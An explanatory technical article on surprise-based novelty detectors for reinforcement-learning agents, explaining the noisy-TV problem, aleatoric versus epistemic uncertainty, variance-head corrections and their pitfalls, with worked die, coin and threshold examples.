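# Telling unfamiliar states from merely random ones in surprise-based detectors

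## Surprise detectors and the noisy-TV problem

A surprise-based detector is a program that monitors a learning agent and raises an alarm when events differ from a model's predictions. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image or a set of joint angles), chooses an action, and receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how well it is doing. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The state is the situation the agent is actually in, which the observation may show only in part.

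People design rewards with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She trains a perception system to recognize the terrain she expects and uses its output in a reward for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. If the robot meets lava, which the perception system was never trained on, the system's output is meaningless and the reward that depends on it is arbitrary. The robot may drive straight into the lava because it is still maximizing the reward Alice wrote, even though that reward no longer matches what she wanted.

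Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of Alice's wishes and plan cautiously where that evidence is lacking. An alarm is a more modest remedy that leaves the reward unchanged and is meant to flag states where nobody has reason to trust it, preferably before the agent acts there. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) describe two possible responses to the alarm. The agent can halt while an operator works out how to retrain it, which makes sense for a robot among people or a program that handles money, or it can try to update its own policy on the spot. A planner can also use the signal before the agent acts. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) describes a planner that penalizes plans that stray from the states in the training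 data, which also biases it against anything unseen.

### How a detector works

Most of these detectors use a world model, a learned model that predicts the next observation, or a compressed code of it, from the history and the action. The simplest measure of surprise is the prediction error, the distance between the predicted observation and the actual one. If the model gives probabilities instead of a single guess, the usual measure is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In base 2, an event with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and an event with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits.

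The detector turns such a measure into a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses a setup that is now fairly typical. The agent's policy stays fixed, the detector learns only from runs in which nothing is wrong, and a separate batch of such runs sets the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms in familiar states but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar ones.

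Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use a trained world model to predict fifteen steps ahead, then average the prediction errors separately for observations and reward. The method raises an alarm if either average strays more than three standard deviations from its running mean. It quickly detected the damage when they halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walking figure. For a subtler change, they pulled socks over the rear wheels of a model car. The car slid through corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed. The model's prediction of the car's turning rate was clearly wrong, but averaging that error with those of the other variables probably diluted it.

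### Where the noisy TV comes from

The best-known flaw of prediction error came to light in research on exploration. When rewards are rare, an agent that wanders at random may never find one, so researchers add a reward for curiosity. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early version of this idea, which rewards the agent whenever its world model's expectations don't match reality. As the model learns a region, its errors shrink, the reward fades, and the agent moves on to something it cannot yet predict. But if parts of the world are random, the agent ends up at those "inherently unpredictable" parts, because the model keeps making errors there and the reward never stops. Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of the errors themselves.

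The 1991 experiment used an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. A screen appears later, in Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), where an agent sits in front of white noise and receives highly unpredictable but uninteresting data. The name "noisy-TV problem" came later still, and its exact origin is unclear. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) already calls the problem "a common thought experiment".

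They also tested the noisy TV in an experiment. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal that gave the only outside reward. Without curiosity it never got there, but with an added reward for prediction error it typically learned to get there every time. When they put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long enough training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, explain that an agent rewarded for the errors of its predictive model heads for local sources of randomness, such as TV static or coin flips. Broadly, a noisy TV is any source of endless unpredictable observations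 that holds the attention of an agent or detector driven by prediction error.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish two forms of the noisy-TV problem. The TV may already be on, or the agent may hold the remote and produce the noise through its own actions. They consider robust exploration near either kind of noise an open problem, despite more than thirty years of proposed fixes.

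Noise causes false alarms in a detector, but it cannot lure the detector anywhere because a detector doesn't steer. The score stays high in front of the TV, so the alarm keeps sounding even in a place that is very familiar to the agent. Operators can start to ignore the alarm, or they can raise the threshold until the TV no longer triggers it, and then genuinely unfamiliar states may go undetected. Mittag and colleagues call a large prediction error "ambiguous". It may mean that something is wrong, or only that this part of the world is always hard to predict.

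Noise is in one respect less of a problem for a detector than for a curious agent. A curious agent seeks out the most unpredictable noise it can find, so a single TV can ruin its exploration of a whole maze. A detector is affected only when the ordinary work of the agent it monitors takes that agent past something random. For a robot outdoors, with wind and traffic around it, that may still be most of the time.

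### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance and would remain even if the process behind the outcomes were fully known. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili might think the coin equally likely to land heads or tails, and "kichwa" equally likely to mean head or tail. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land before it is tossed. A detector for unfamiliar states should respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, although the boundary between them is less clear than this example suggests.

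### Before the step or after it

Scores also differ in the inputs they use. An input-based score uses only the current observation or chosen action, without comparing a predicted outcome with the real one. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues proposed against the noisy TV, is an example. It trains one network to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights, and the score is the imitation error on the current observation. An outcome-based score compares what happened with what the model predicted, so it can be computed only after the step. Domberg and Schildbach's score, the gap between predicted and measured values, is outcome-based.

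An input-based score can react to the look of the lava while Alice's robot is still on the grass. An outcome-based score may also react in time if the world model failed to predict a camera image that shows the lava. But if the unfamiliar thing is an action's effect, an outcome-based score can react only after the robot acts, which is too late if the action takes it into lava. Outcome-based scores have the advantage when a change doesn't show in the input. For example, a floor that has become slippery may look the same as before, so the robot can detect the change only from the outcome of moving on it.

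### Frozen and learning models

A curious agent's model keeps learning, but Domberg and Schildbach note that robots with learned controllers are usually deployed with fixed parameters. A model frozen in this way gives the same score to the same observation after the same history, no matter how often the agent encounters it. A strange object therefore keeps setting off the alarm for as long as it is present, and so does a noisy TV.

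If the model keeps learning, its errors about the strange object fade as it learns to predict it, while its errors about the static persist. Several remedies for the noisy-TV problem depend on this difference, which makes them awkward to apply to a frozen model. In Domberg and Schildbach's system, the model stays fixed until an alarm, then trains until its errors and other learning signals settle.

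An alarm that fades as the world model learns is only partly good for safety. Once the model has learned how lava behaves, lava no longer triggers the alarm, even though nobody has checked Alice's reward and it is still as wrong about lava as it was on the first day.

### Five test cases

Five small situations are enough to pull the different scores apart.

| Case | What the agent meets | Should the alarm fire? |
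|---|---|---|
| The familiar die | A fair die whose rolls the agent has watched many times | No |
| The static screen | A screen, long in view, on which every frame is a new random image | No |
| The weather | Partly predictable outcomes in a climate the agent has long observed | No |
| The new tile | A floor tile the agent has never seen, fully predictable once learned | Yes, at first sight if possible |
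| The swapped die | A die that always shows six, in place of the familiar one | Yes, after a short run of sixes |

A familiar die is the simplest example of the noisy-TV problem. The agent knows everything about the die except the next number, so every alarm from its surprise detector is false.

The static screen looks like the same problem but is harder. Even a screen of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible frames, about 10³⁰, so in practice no frame ever repeats. A detector that compares each image with past images will classify every one as new, even though it should raise no alarm, because the screen itself is familiar. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) makes the general point that noisy regions reliably produce novelty as well as surprise. The result therefore depends heavily on the detector's input. The experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026)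 uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells, half of which display random pixels, and runs random network distillation twice, once on the pixels and once on the cell's coordinates, which, unlike random pixels, repeat from visit to visit.

A weather model that has seen many cloudy mornings forecasts better than one that has seen none, but it still gets plenty of days wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow a contrast between a forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50% and one who offers 20% as a best estimate from too little data. The agent in this test case has a long weather record, so an ordinary wet day after a 20% forecast is no reason for an alarm. If it had just arrived in a new climate with the same forecast, an alarm would be right.

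The new tile is like the lava, except that it may be harmless. The alarm should fire anyway, since nobody wrote the reward with this tile in mind. An outcome-based score can miss the tile if the model happens to predict its effects correctly from experience of other tiles. Mittag and colleagues describe the same gap, in which an agent is in unfamiliar territory but each transition remains perfectly predictable. They tried to detect such cases with an input-based score that measures how far the current state and action lie from those in clean runs, but adding it to their main score brought no discernible benefit. That is weak evidence against input-based scores, because they set out to study corrupted observations, failing actuators and altered dynamics, which tend to disturb the transitions themselves.

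The swapped die poses the opposite problem. If the new die looks like the old one, an input-based score can't detect the swap before the roll. A single six doesn't prove a swap either, since a fair die rolls a six one time in six on average. Ten sixes in a row have odds of about one in 60 million with a fair die, and a good alarm should fire well before the tenth. Yet a frozen model of the fair die gives each six a probability of one sixth, or about 2.6 bits of surprise, the same as for every roll before the swap. The score of a detector that rates one roll at a time therefore doesn't change, although the die has gone from completely random to completely predictable.

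## Why prediction error keeps flagging random states

The fair die and its loaded replacement get the same score on every roll because the score measures the gap between a prediction and an outcome, and both chance and ignorance widen that gap.

### Squared error and Shannon surprise

If an observation is a single number, the squared prediction error is (y − f)², where f is the prediction and y is the actual value. For an image or a set of joint angles, the detector sums or averages the squares over all pixels or joints. Shannon surprise is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of y, or its probability density if y is continuous.

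The two are closely related. Suppose the model predicts a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean f and standard deviation σ. Its surprise, in natural logarithms, is then

(y − f)² / 2σ² + log σ + a constant.

If σ is the same everywhere, this is the squared error, rescaled and shifted. In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues therefore treat squared error as the surprise of a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Anyone who measures surprise by squared error in effect assumes that the world is equally noisy everywhere, which is rarely true.

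### Noise, bias and variance

The expected squared error splits into three parts. Imagine many copies of the model, each trained on its own random sample of experience from the same world. For a given state, let m be the true average outcome, f the prediction of one copy, and a the average prediction of all the copies. The error of one copy is then

y − f = (y − m) + (m − a) + (a − f).

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross-products. Averaged over outcomes and training samples, the cross-products vanish. The first part averages zero and doesn't depend on the training data, the second is a constant, and the third averages zero over the copies. What remains is

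average of (y − f)² = average of (y − m)² + (m − a)² + average of (f − a)².

The first term on the right is the noise, or how widely outcomes scatter around their average. The second is the squared bias, or how far off the copies are on average. The third is the variance, or how much the copies differ because they learned from different samples.

For example, a model might treat the faces of a die as numbers and predict the average of the rolls it has seen. The noise is 35/12, or about 2.92, and the variance term is the noise divided by the number of rolls seen. The expected squared error is therefore 5.83 after one roll, 3.21 after ten and 2.92 after a thousand, and more rolls will never bring it below the noise.

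This model has no bias. A model that starts from a guess of zero and moves gradually towards the data has some, but that bias shrinks as the rolls accumulate. A model that can only fit straight lines stays biased about a curved relationship however much data it gets. More data therefore reduces the variance term and some of the bias, but not the rest of the error.

A detector for unfamiliar states should respond only to the part of the prediction error that shrinks. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use the same three-way split to explain how curiosity goes wrong. The agent should look for a large variance term, but it observes only the total, which can also be large because of noise or bias. Even a perfect model doesn't solve this problem because, as Burda and colleagues point out, its expected surprise equals the entropy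 of the outcome, which is the average surprise, in bits, that chance alone produces.

### Four sources of error

In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

1. **Too little data.** The model has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only one of the four that makes prediction error useful for exploration.
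2. **Randomness.** The thing to predict is itself random, like static or a coin flip.
3. **A model that is too limited.** It lacks necessary information, or it is too simple for what it has to predict.
4. **Failed optimization.** A good enough model exists, but training doesn't find it.

In practice a prediction error usually mixes all four. The third and fourth can produce a noisy TV without any randomness. A screen that repeats the same film is predictable, but a model that sees only the current frame may be unable to tell which of two similar scenes comes next, and a small model can't store the whole film. Both will keep making errors. The large-scale study likewise says that poor learning algorithms, overly simple models and partly hidden states can trap a curious agent just as real randomness does.

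A bigger model or an extra sensor can stop false alarms that occur because the model is too limited or lacks information, but no improvement to the model will make a fair die predictable. Random network distillation avoids both sources of error by having the network predict a deterministic target.

### The die, roll by roll

Every roll of the familiar die has a surprise of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and so does every six after the swap. The alarm therefore sounds at every roll if the threshold is below 2.58 bits and never sounds if it is above.

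The run of sixes is the evidence that the die was swapped. Four sixes in a row have a probability of 1/1296 with a fair die, so a detector that waited for such a run would give a false alarm about once every 1,554 rolls. But its designer would have to choose sixes in advance. A detector that looked for four in a row of any face would give a false alarm about once every 259 rolls, and it would have to wait for five in a row to reduce that to about once every 1,555.

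Some practical alarms also wait for several scores in a row, but they require each score to be high. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only when its score stays above a threshold for a fixed number of consecutive frames, so one noisy frame can't trigger it. The threshold allows false alarms in a small, fixed fraction of successful runs. This rule would miss the swapped die, because no single roll scores higher than usual, and it would still flag a noisy TV if every frame scored high.

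Squared error does a little better on the swapped die, mostly by luck. The model predicts 3.5, so if the new die always shows six, each roll gives an error of 6.25, and the running average rises from 2.92 to 6.25 after the swap. If the new die always showed three, the average would fall to 0.25, and a detector that responds only to high scores would miss the swap.

### One threshold for two states

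Noise causes misses as well as false alarms when its level varies between states. Suppose an agent moves between two familiar states and in each predicts one number as accurately as the noise allows. Its errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the noisy state and 0.1 in the quiet state.

Limiting false alarms in the noisy state to 1% of readings requires a squared-error threshold of 6.63, the square of 2.576. If a fault in the quiet state then puts the outcome 2 away from the prediction, the error is 20 standard deviations, which chance would practically never produce there. But the squared error is only about 4, so the detector misses it. An error in the quiet state would have to reach nearly 26 standard deviations to set off the alarm.

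Setting the threshold by the quiet state is no better, because about 80% of ordinary readings in the noisy state exceed the quiet state's 1% level of 0.066. Pooling the two states doesn't help much either. If the agent spends half its time in each state and the operators accept false alarms in 1% of all readings, the threshold is about 5.41, and the detector still misses the jump.

Something similar happens with actual world models. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports that most changes to the test environments raised the average observation error, but some were indistinguishable from noise. Changes to the whole environment often led to small errors across many variables, while local changes led to larger errors in a few. The paper suggests weighting the variables by how much they matter. For a car, a sideways error matters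 more than one along the direction of travel, which the driver can correct more easily. Choosing these weights requires knowledge of the task, and weighting doesn't determine whether an error came from chance.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

One way to deal with noise is to keep it out of the prediction. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict every pixel, so its error stays high, even though the leaves don't affect it. They divide the causes of change in an observation into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it can't control that don't affect it. They argue that a good set of features covers the first two and ignores the third.

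The features come from an inverse-dynamics task. One network compresses the observations before and after a step into two short lists of numbers, the features, and learns to infer the agent's action from them. Leaves don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. A second network then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the curiosity reward.

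Pathak and colleagues tested agents in a maze based on the video game *Doom*, with 40% of each agent's view replaced by white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

The noise in that test was unrelated to the agent's actions, but in the maze that Burda and colleagues built, the agent itself changed the TV's channel. They designed this experiment to bring out the problem because they had seen no sign of it in their experiments on games. The TV slowed learning both with inverse-dynamics features and with features from a fixed random network. For the inverse-dynamics features, the likely reason is that a new picture on the screen reveals that the agent changed the channel, so the network learns to represent the picture and, with it, the noise.

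This can also happen without an added TV. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found an example in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. A curious agent with inverse-dynamics features ended up repeatedly driving in and out and dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict the banks' new locations or the explosions.

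These features are also risky for a safety alarm because, as Burda and colleagues warn, they may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include the other driver's car, but the training task rewards only information that helps identify the agent's own action. An alarm that uses these features might not react to a stranger who walks into a robot's workspace, or to a new floor tile whose only difference, until the robot steps on it, is its color.

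### Predicting the noise as well

A more direct fix is to estimate how noisy each state is and correct its score accordingly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with aleatoric mapping agents, which use a network with two output heads that share most of their layers. One head predicts the next observation, and the other predicts the variance, which is the expected squared distance between that observation and the first head's prediction.

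Nobody tells the network the true variance. It learns the variance from its own errors, through a loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that for a single number is

(y − f)² / σ² + λ log σ²,

where f and σ² are the two outputs and λ is a setting. A large σ² reduces the first term, so it pays off where errors are large, but the second term makes it costly everywhere else. If the average squared error in some state is E, the loss is lowest at σ² = E/λ. With λ = 1, the predicted variance therefore settles at the average squared error.

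The agent's curiosity reward is then

squared error − η × predicted variance,

added up over all parts of the observation, where η is a second setting, usually 1 or 2. A transition that is noisy in the expected way earns about zero on average. A transition with larger errors than the network predicted earns a positive reward.

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network was given one digit and trained to predict a second image, which was identical if the first digit was a 0 and a random digit from 2 to 9 if it was a 1. A network trained on squared error alone continued to make much larger errors on the random pairs, so a curious agent would have kept returning to them. The network with two heads predicted high variance over most of the image for the random pairs, and both kinds of pair eventually earned equal rewards.

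The second test used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors. One action did nothing except fill about half of the agent's next observation with random integers. This noisy TV made an agent driven by squared error visit far fewer states, but it hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent in either the four-room or six-room version.

That success depended heavily on λ. With η = 1, a count from one of the sixteen parallel copies of the agent gave these numbers of new states:

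| λ | New states without the TV | New states with the TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that MiniGrid observations are sparse, so the network tends not to predict uncertainty, and that a small λ counteracts this. The formula suggests another reason a small λ helps. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is ten times the actual squared error. Subtracting that variance from the error would make almost every reward from the TV negative, and the MiniGrid agents replaced negative rewards with zero. With λ = 1, the rewards from the TV should average zero before that replacement, but replacing the negative ones makes the average positive, so the TV attracts the agents again. The good result at λ = 0.1 may therefore be due more to overestimating the noise than to estimating it accurately.

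*Curiosity-Critic* also subtracts from the prediction error, but it uses a separate network, the critic, to estimate how much to subtract. The critic predicts the error that will remain on a transition once the world model has learned all it can. This is easier than predicting the transition itself, because the critic only needs to learn how hard the transition is to predict, so it can become useful earlier than the world model. *Curiosity-Critic* treats plain prediction error as the special case in which the remaining error is assumed to be zero everywhere, which is correct only if nothing in the environment is random.

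### Subtracting and dividing

Subtracting the variance works better for a reward than for an alarm. An agent learns from the total of many rewards, so positive and negative ones cancel out. In the noisy state from earlier, with a variance of 1, the squared error averages 1, so the reward after subtraction averages 0. Over a thousand readings, the average reward will usually be within 0.1 of 0, so the agent has no reason to stay.

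An alarm, however, can go off at a single reading. Subtracting 1 lowers every score by 1 but leaves their spread unchanged. In the noisy state, 1% of readings exceed 6.63 before the subtraction, and 1% exceed 5.63 after it. The jump of 2 in the quiet state now scores 3.99, and the detector still misses it. A reward needs noise with a mean of zero, but an alarm needs noise with a short tail, so that very high scores are rare where nothing is wrong.

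The tail matters more when the detector takes readings more often. At 20 readings per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every five seconds. Reducing that to about one an hour would require a threshold of nearly 19 on squared error, and subtraction would lower that threshold only to about 18.

A detector can shorten the tail by averaging. Over 100 readings, the 1% level in the noisy state drops to 1.36, or 0.36 after subtraction. If the outcome in the quiet state stays 2 away from the prediction, the average crosses that level after about nine readings, in less than half a second. But a single jump adds only 0.04 to the average, so the detector still misses it.

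How well subtracting the variance works also depends on the kind of noise. On the static screen of black-or-white pixels, the best prediction for every pixel is halfway between black and white. If black is 0 and white is 1, the squared error is always 0.25 per pixel, which equals the variance, so every frame scores zero after subtraction. This removes the false alarms, but the detector also can't notice that the screen has gone black, since a black frame scores zero too. On the familiar die, subtraction leaves a score of 3.33 for every one and every six, which make up a third of all rolls.

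The obvious alternative is to divide the squared error by the predicted variance. This measures each error against what is normal for that state, so one threshold can serve both:

| Score | 1% level, noisy state | 1% level, quiet state | Jump of 2 in the quiet state | Detected with the noisy state's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 6.63 | 0.066 | 4 | No |
| After subtracting the variance | 5.63 | 0.056 | 3.99 | No |
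| After dividing by the variance | 6.63 | 6.63 | 400 | Yes |

Shannon surprise performs almost as well here as dividing the error by σ, provided the model predicts σ for each state. The log σ term slightly lowers the score in the quiet state, so an error there must reach 3.4 standard deviations to cross the noisy state's 1% level, compared with 2.6 with division.

Dividing the squared prediction error by the noise variance corrects for the width of the noise but not its shape. Suppose a sensor reads 10 once in every hundred readings and 0 otherwise. Its variance is about 1, but each spike still scores about 99 after division. The detector will give a false alarm on 1% of readings unless its threshold is above 99, and a threshold that high will make it miss many unfamiliar states.

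*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robotic-crane alarm that divides each prediction error by the model's predicted standard deviation and averages the result over a short window. The alarm then measures how far this average lies from its usual values in normal runs, which also set the threshold. The team tested it on 240 runs with human operators, of which 80 were normal and the rest included a collision or a weakened motor. A normal run counted as correct only if the alarm stayed silent throughout, so a long tail of high scores would have lowered its accuracy. The system beat the best rival method by 26% with noisy position estimates from cameras alone, and by 3% with accurate motion capture. These gains can't be attributed to division alone, because the system also uses a second signal, an estimate of the crane's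 physical properties, such as the strength of its motors.

Rescaling doesn't always help. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compares several scores on short recordings of a simulated pushing task, 700 of them normal and 5,250 artificially disturbed. Plain prediction error scored the disturbed recording higher than the normal one in 98.2% of pairs, compared with 97.2% for an error scaled by a measure of spread. The difference is small, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which division helps only if the noise differs between states and is estimated well.

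### When the variance head hides something new

Both corrections rely on the variance head to predict only noise, but its training doesn't ensure that. As Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, the predicted variance absorbs all of the remaining error, which is then treated as aleatoric. If the network predicts something badly because it hasn't learned it yet, the loss falls when the variance head predicts more noise.

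Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* how this can become permanent. They trained a network to predict both a mean and a variance on a simple sine wave with very little noise. After ten million updates, it still fitted part of the wave badly and predicted a large variance there. A network trained on squared error alone found the best fit in about 100,000 updates.

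The cause is the division by σ² in the loss. During training, the gradient that corrects a prediction is proportional to the error divided by the predicted variance. Where the network predicts badly, the variance head soon raises σ², which weakens the gradient and slows the correction. Well-fitted points get a small σ², which strengthens their gradient, so they improve further. By the end of training, the badly fitted part of the wave had about a hundredth of the influence it would have had with equal weighting.

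The same thing happened with a network trained to predict how objects move. It treated some examples as noise, but on inspection these were "the most important data points", because they captured the more complicated physical interactions. A detector with such a network would treat large errors as normal where objects interact, so it could miss a real fault there.

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power β. With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the network learns its predictions as it would from squared error. They found that β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise.

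Large networks can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) describe two extremes. A network with enough capacity can fit every training example exactly, including the noise, and shrink its predicted variance to zero. But even a slight penalty on complex predictions can push it to predict the same value everywhere and treat all variation as noise. They found a sharp boundary between the two extremes when the penalties were weak, with good solutions only in a limited range of settings. Training may not recover from either extreme. According to *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the loss can become undefined as the variance approaches zero, and the signal that would correct the variance fades as it grows very large.

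An alarm that divides prediction error by the noise the network predicts depends on that prediction being accurate. If the predicted variance is a hundredth of the true variance, about 80% of ordinary readings exceed a threshold that only 1% should exceed. If the network attributes all of its error to noise, hardly any readings exceed the threshold.

Jordahn and colleagues recommend training the network to predict first, then freezing it and fitting the variance on data it hasn't seen. The variance doesn't collapse, because the network can't have memorized the noise in those data, and a growing variance can no longer hold back the predictions. They also disagree with Seitzer and colleagues about how serious the slow learning is. They mostly didn't see it in their experiments, and many of the older methods did well once training had run long enough and separate data had corrected the scale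 of the variance. Their approach suits a frozen detector, whose designers already set aside normal runs to choose the threshold.

None of this constrains what the variance head predicts in a state unlike any in its data. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty may become less reliable the further an agent moves into new territory, which is where an alarm is most needed. Suppose the agent steps onto the new tile and the outcome is 2 away from the prediction. If the variance head predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, the score after division is 400 and the alarm sounds. If it predicts 1, perhaps because the tile looks a little like gravel, the score is 4 and the detector misses the tile. A separate set of data from normal runs can't correct that estimate, because the tile doesn't appear in those runs.

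## What separates chance from lack of knowledge

A network with a variance head can't represent several quite different predictions as still possible, so its noise estimate also includes uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Separating that uncertainty from chance requires a model that assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses.

### Splitting the entropy

Let θ stand for whatever the model is unsure about, such as the weights of a network or the bias of a coin. Each value of θ leads to its own prediction p(y | θ) for the outcome y. The model's overall prediction p(y) is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each θ. The standard way to split its uncertainty is

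H[p(y)] = average of H[p(y | θ)] + I(y; θ),

where H is the entropy, or average surprise. The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if someone revealed the correct θ. It measures aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the mutual information between θ and y, the average number of bits by which knowing θ would reduce the uncertainty about y. It measures epistemic uncertainty.

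Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias lead to the same prediction, a probability of one half for heads. A trick coin with either two heads or two tails does too, if both are equally likely. The split tells the three apart (all figures are in bits):

| What the model knows about the coin | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
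| It is fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Its bias could be anything, with all values equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The next toss has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit in all three cases, because surprise depends only on the overall prediction. The epistemic part also shrinks with more data, as a detector needs it to. After 100 tosses of the second coin, 50 of them heads, it has fallen from 0.28 bits to about 0.007. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two extremes to a patient seeing several doctors. The doctors may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis, or each may be confident of a different one.

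In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues applied this split to neural networks, partly for use in reinforcement learning. In one test, they drew 750 points from a wavy curve whose noise varied from place to place, with many points at the edges and in the center but few in between. The epistemic part was high where data were scarce, while the total uncertainty did not identify those regions. The result was close to that of a slower reference method, but the results from two other settings of the training procedure were not. The formula is exact, but the numbers it produces depend on how well the network approximates the probabilities of θ.

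Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall did much to popularize the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in machine learning. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) credit Gal's 2016 thesis with the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty add up to the total, and a 2017 paper by Gal and colleagues with linking this idea to the entropy formula. Kendall and Gal applied the distinction to computer vision the same year.

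Depeweg and colleagues also give a version that uses variance instead of entropy. The epistemic part is the variance of the average outcomes that the different values of θ predict, and the aleatoric part is the average of the variances around them. The two versions can disagree about how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a die being fair and being stuck on six. The entropy of the predicted roll, 1.947 bits, splits into 1.292 aleatoric and 0.655 epistemic, and its variance, 3.02, splits into 1.46 and 1.56. If the second possibility is instead a die stuck on three, the entropy figures stay the same, but the epistemic variance drops to 0.06 because a die stuck on three has nearly the same average as a fair one.

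Both versions cover only the hypotheses that the model includes. A model that assigns all its probability to a fair die has no epistemic uncertainty about the die, and it still has none if someone swaps the die and the model isn't updated. The entropy formula doesn't include the true outcome, so it has no counterpart to the bias term in the earlier split of the squared error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss a coin that someone may replace between tosses, and conclude that if such changes are possible, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible.

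### Chance relative to a model

The formula also leaves open what should count as part of θ. In structural engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009) that the label depends on the modeler. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if the modeler sees none.

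In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs. The roll of a fair die is all chance if nobody measures the throw, but it would be predictable if someone could measure the die's starting position and every rotation and movement. They conclude that chance and lack of knowledge can be told apart only relative to a model and its data. This doesn't require a view on whether the universe is deterministic, since people on both sides of that debate treat an unmeasured throw as random.

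Rain forecasting shows the same effect, but only in part. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and a model has no other information. Its uncertainty about rain is 0.72 bits a day, all of it aleatoric once the record is long enough to learn that rate. Now add a barometer that splits the days into two equal groups, with rain on 35% of the days in one and 5% in the other. Once the model has learned both rates, its average uncertainty is 0.61 bits a day. The other 0.11 bits counted as chance in the first model, but came from not having the barometer reading.

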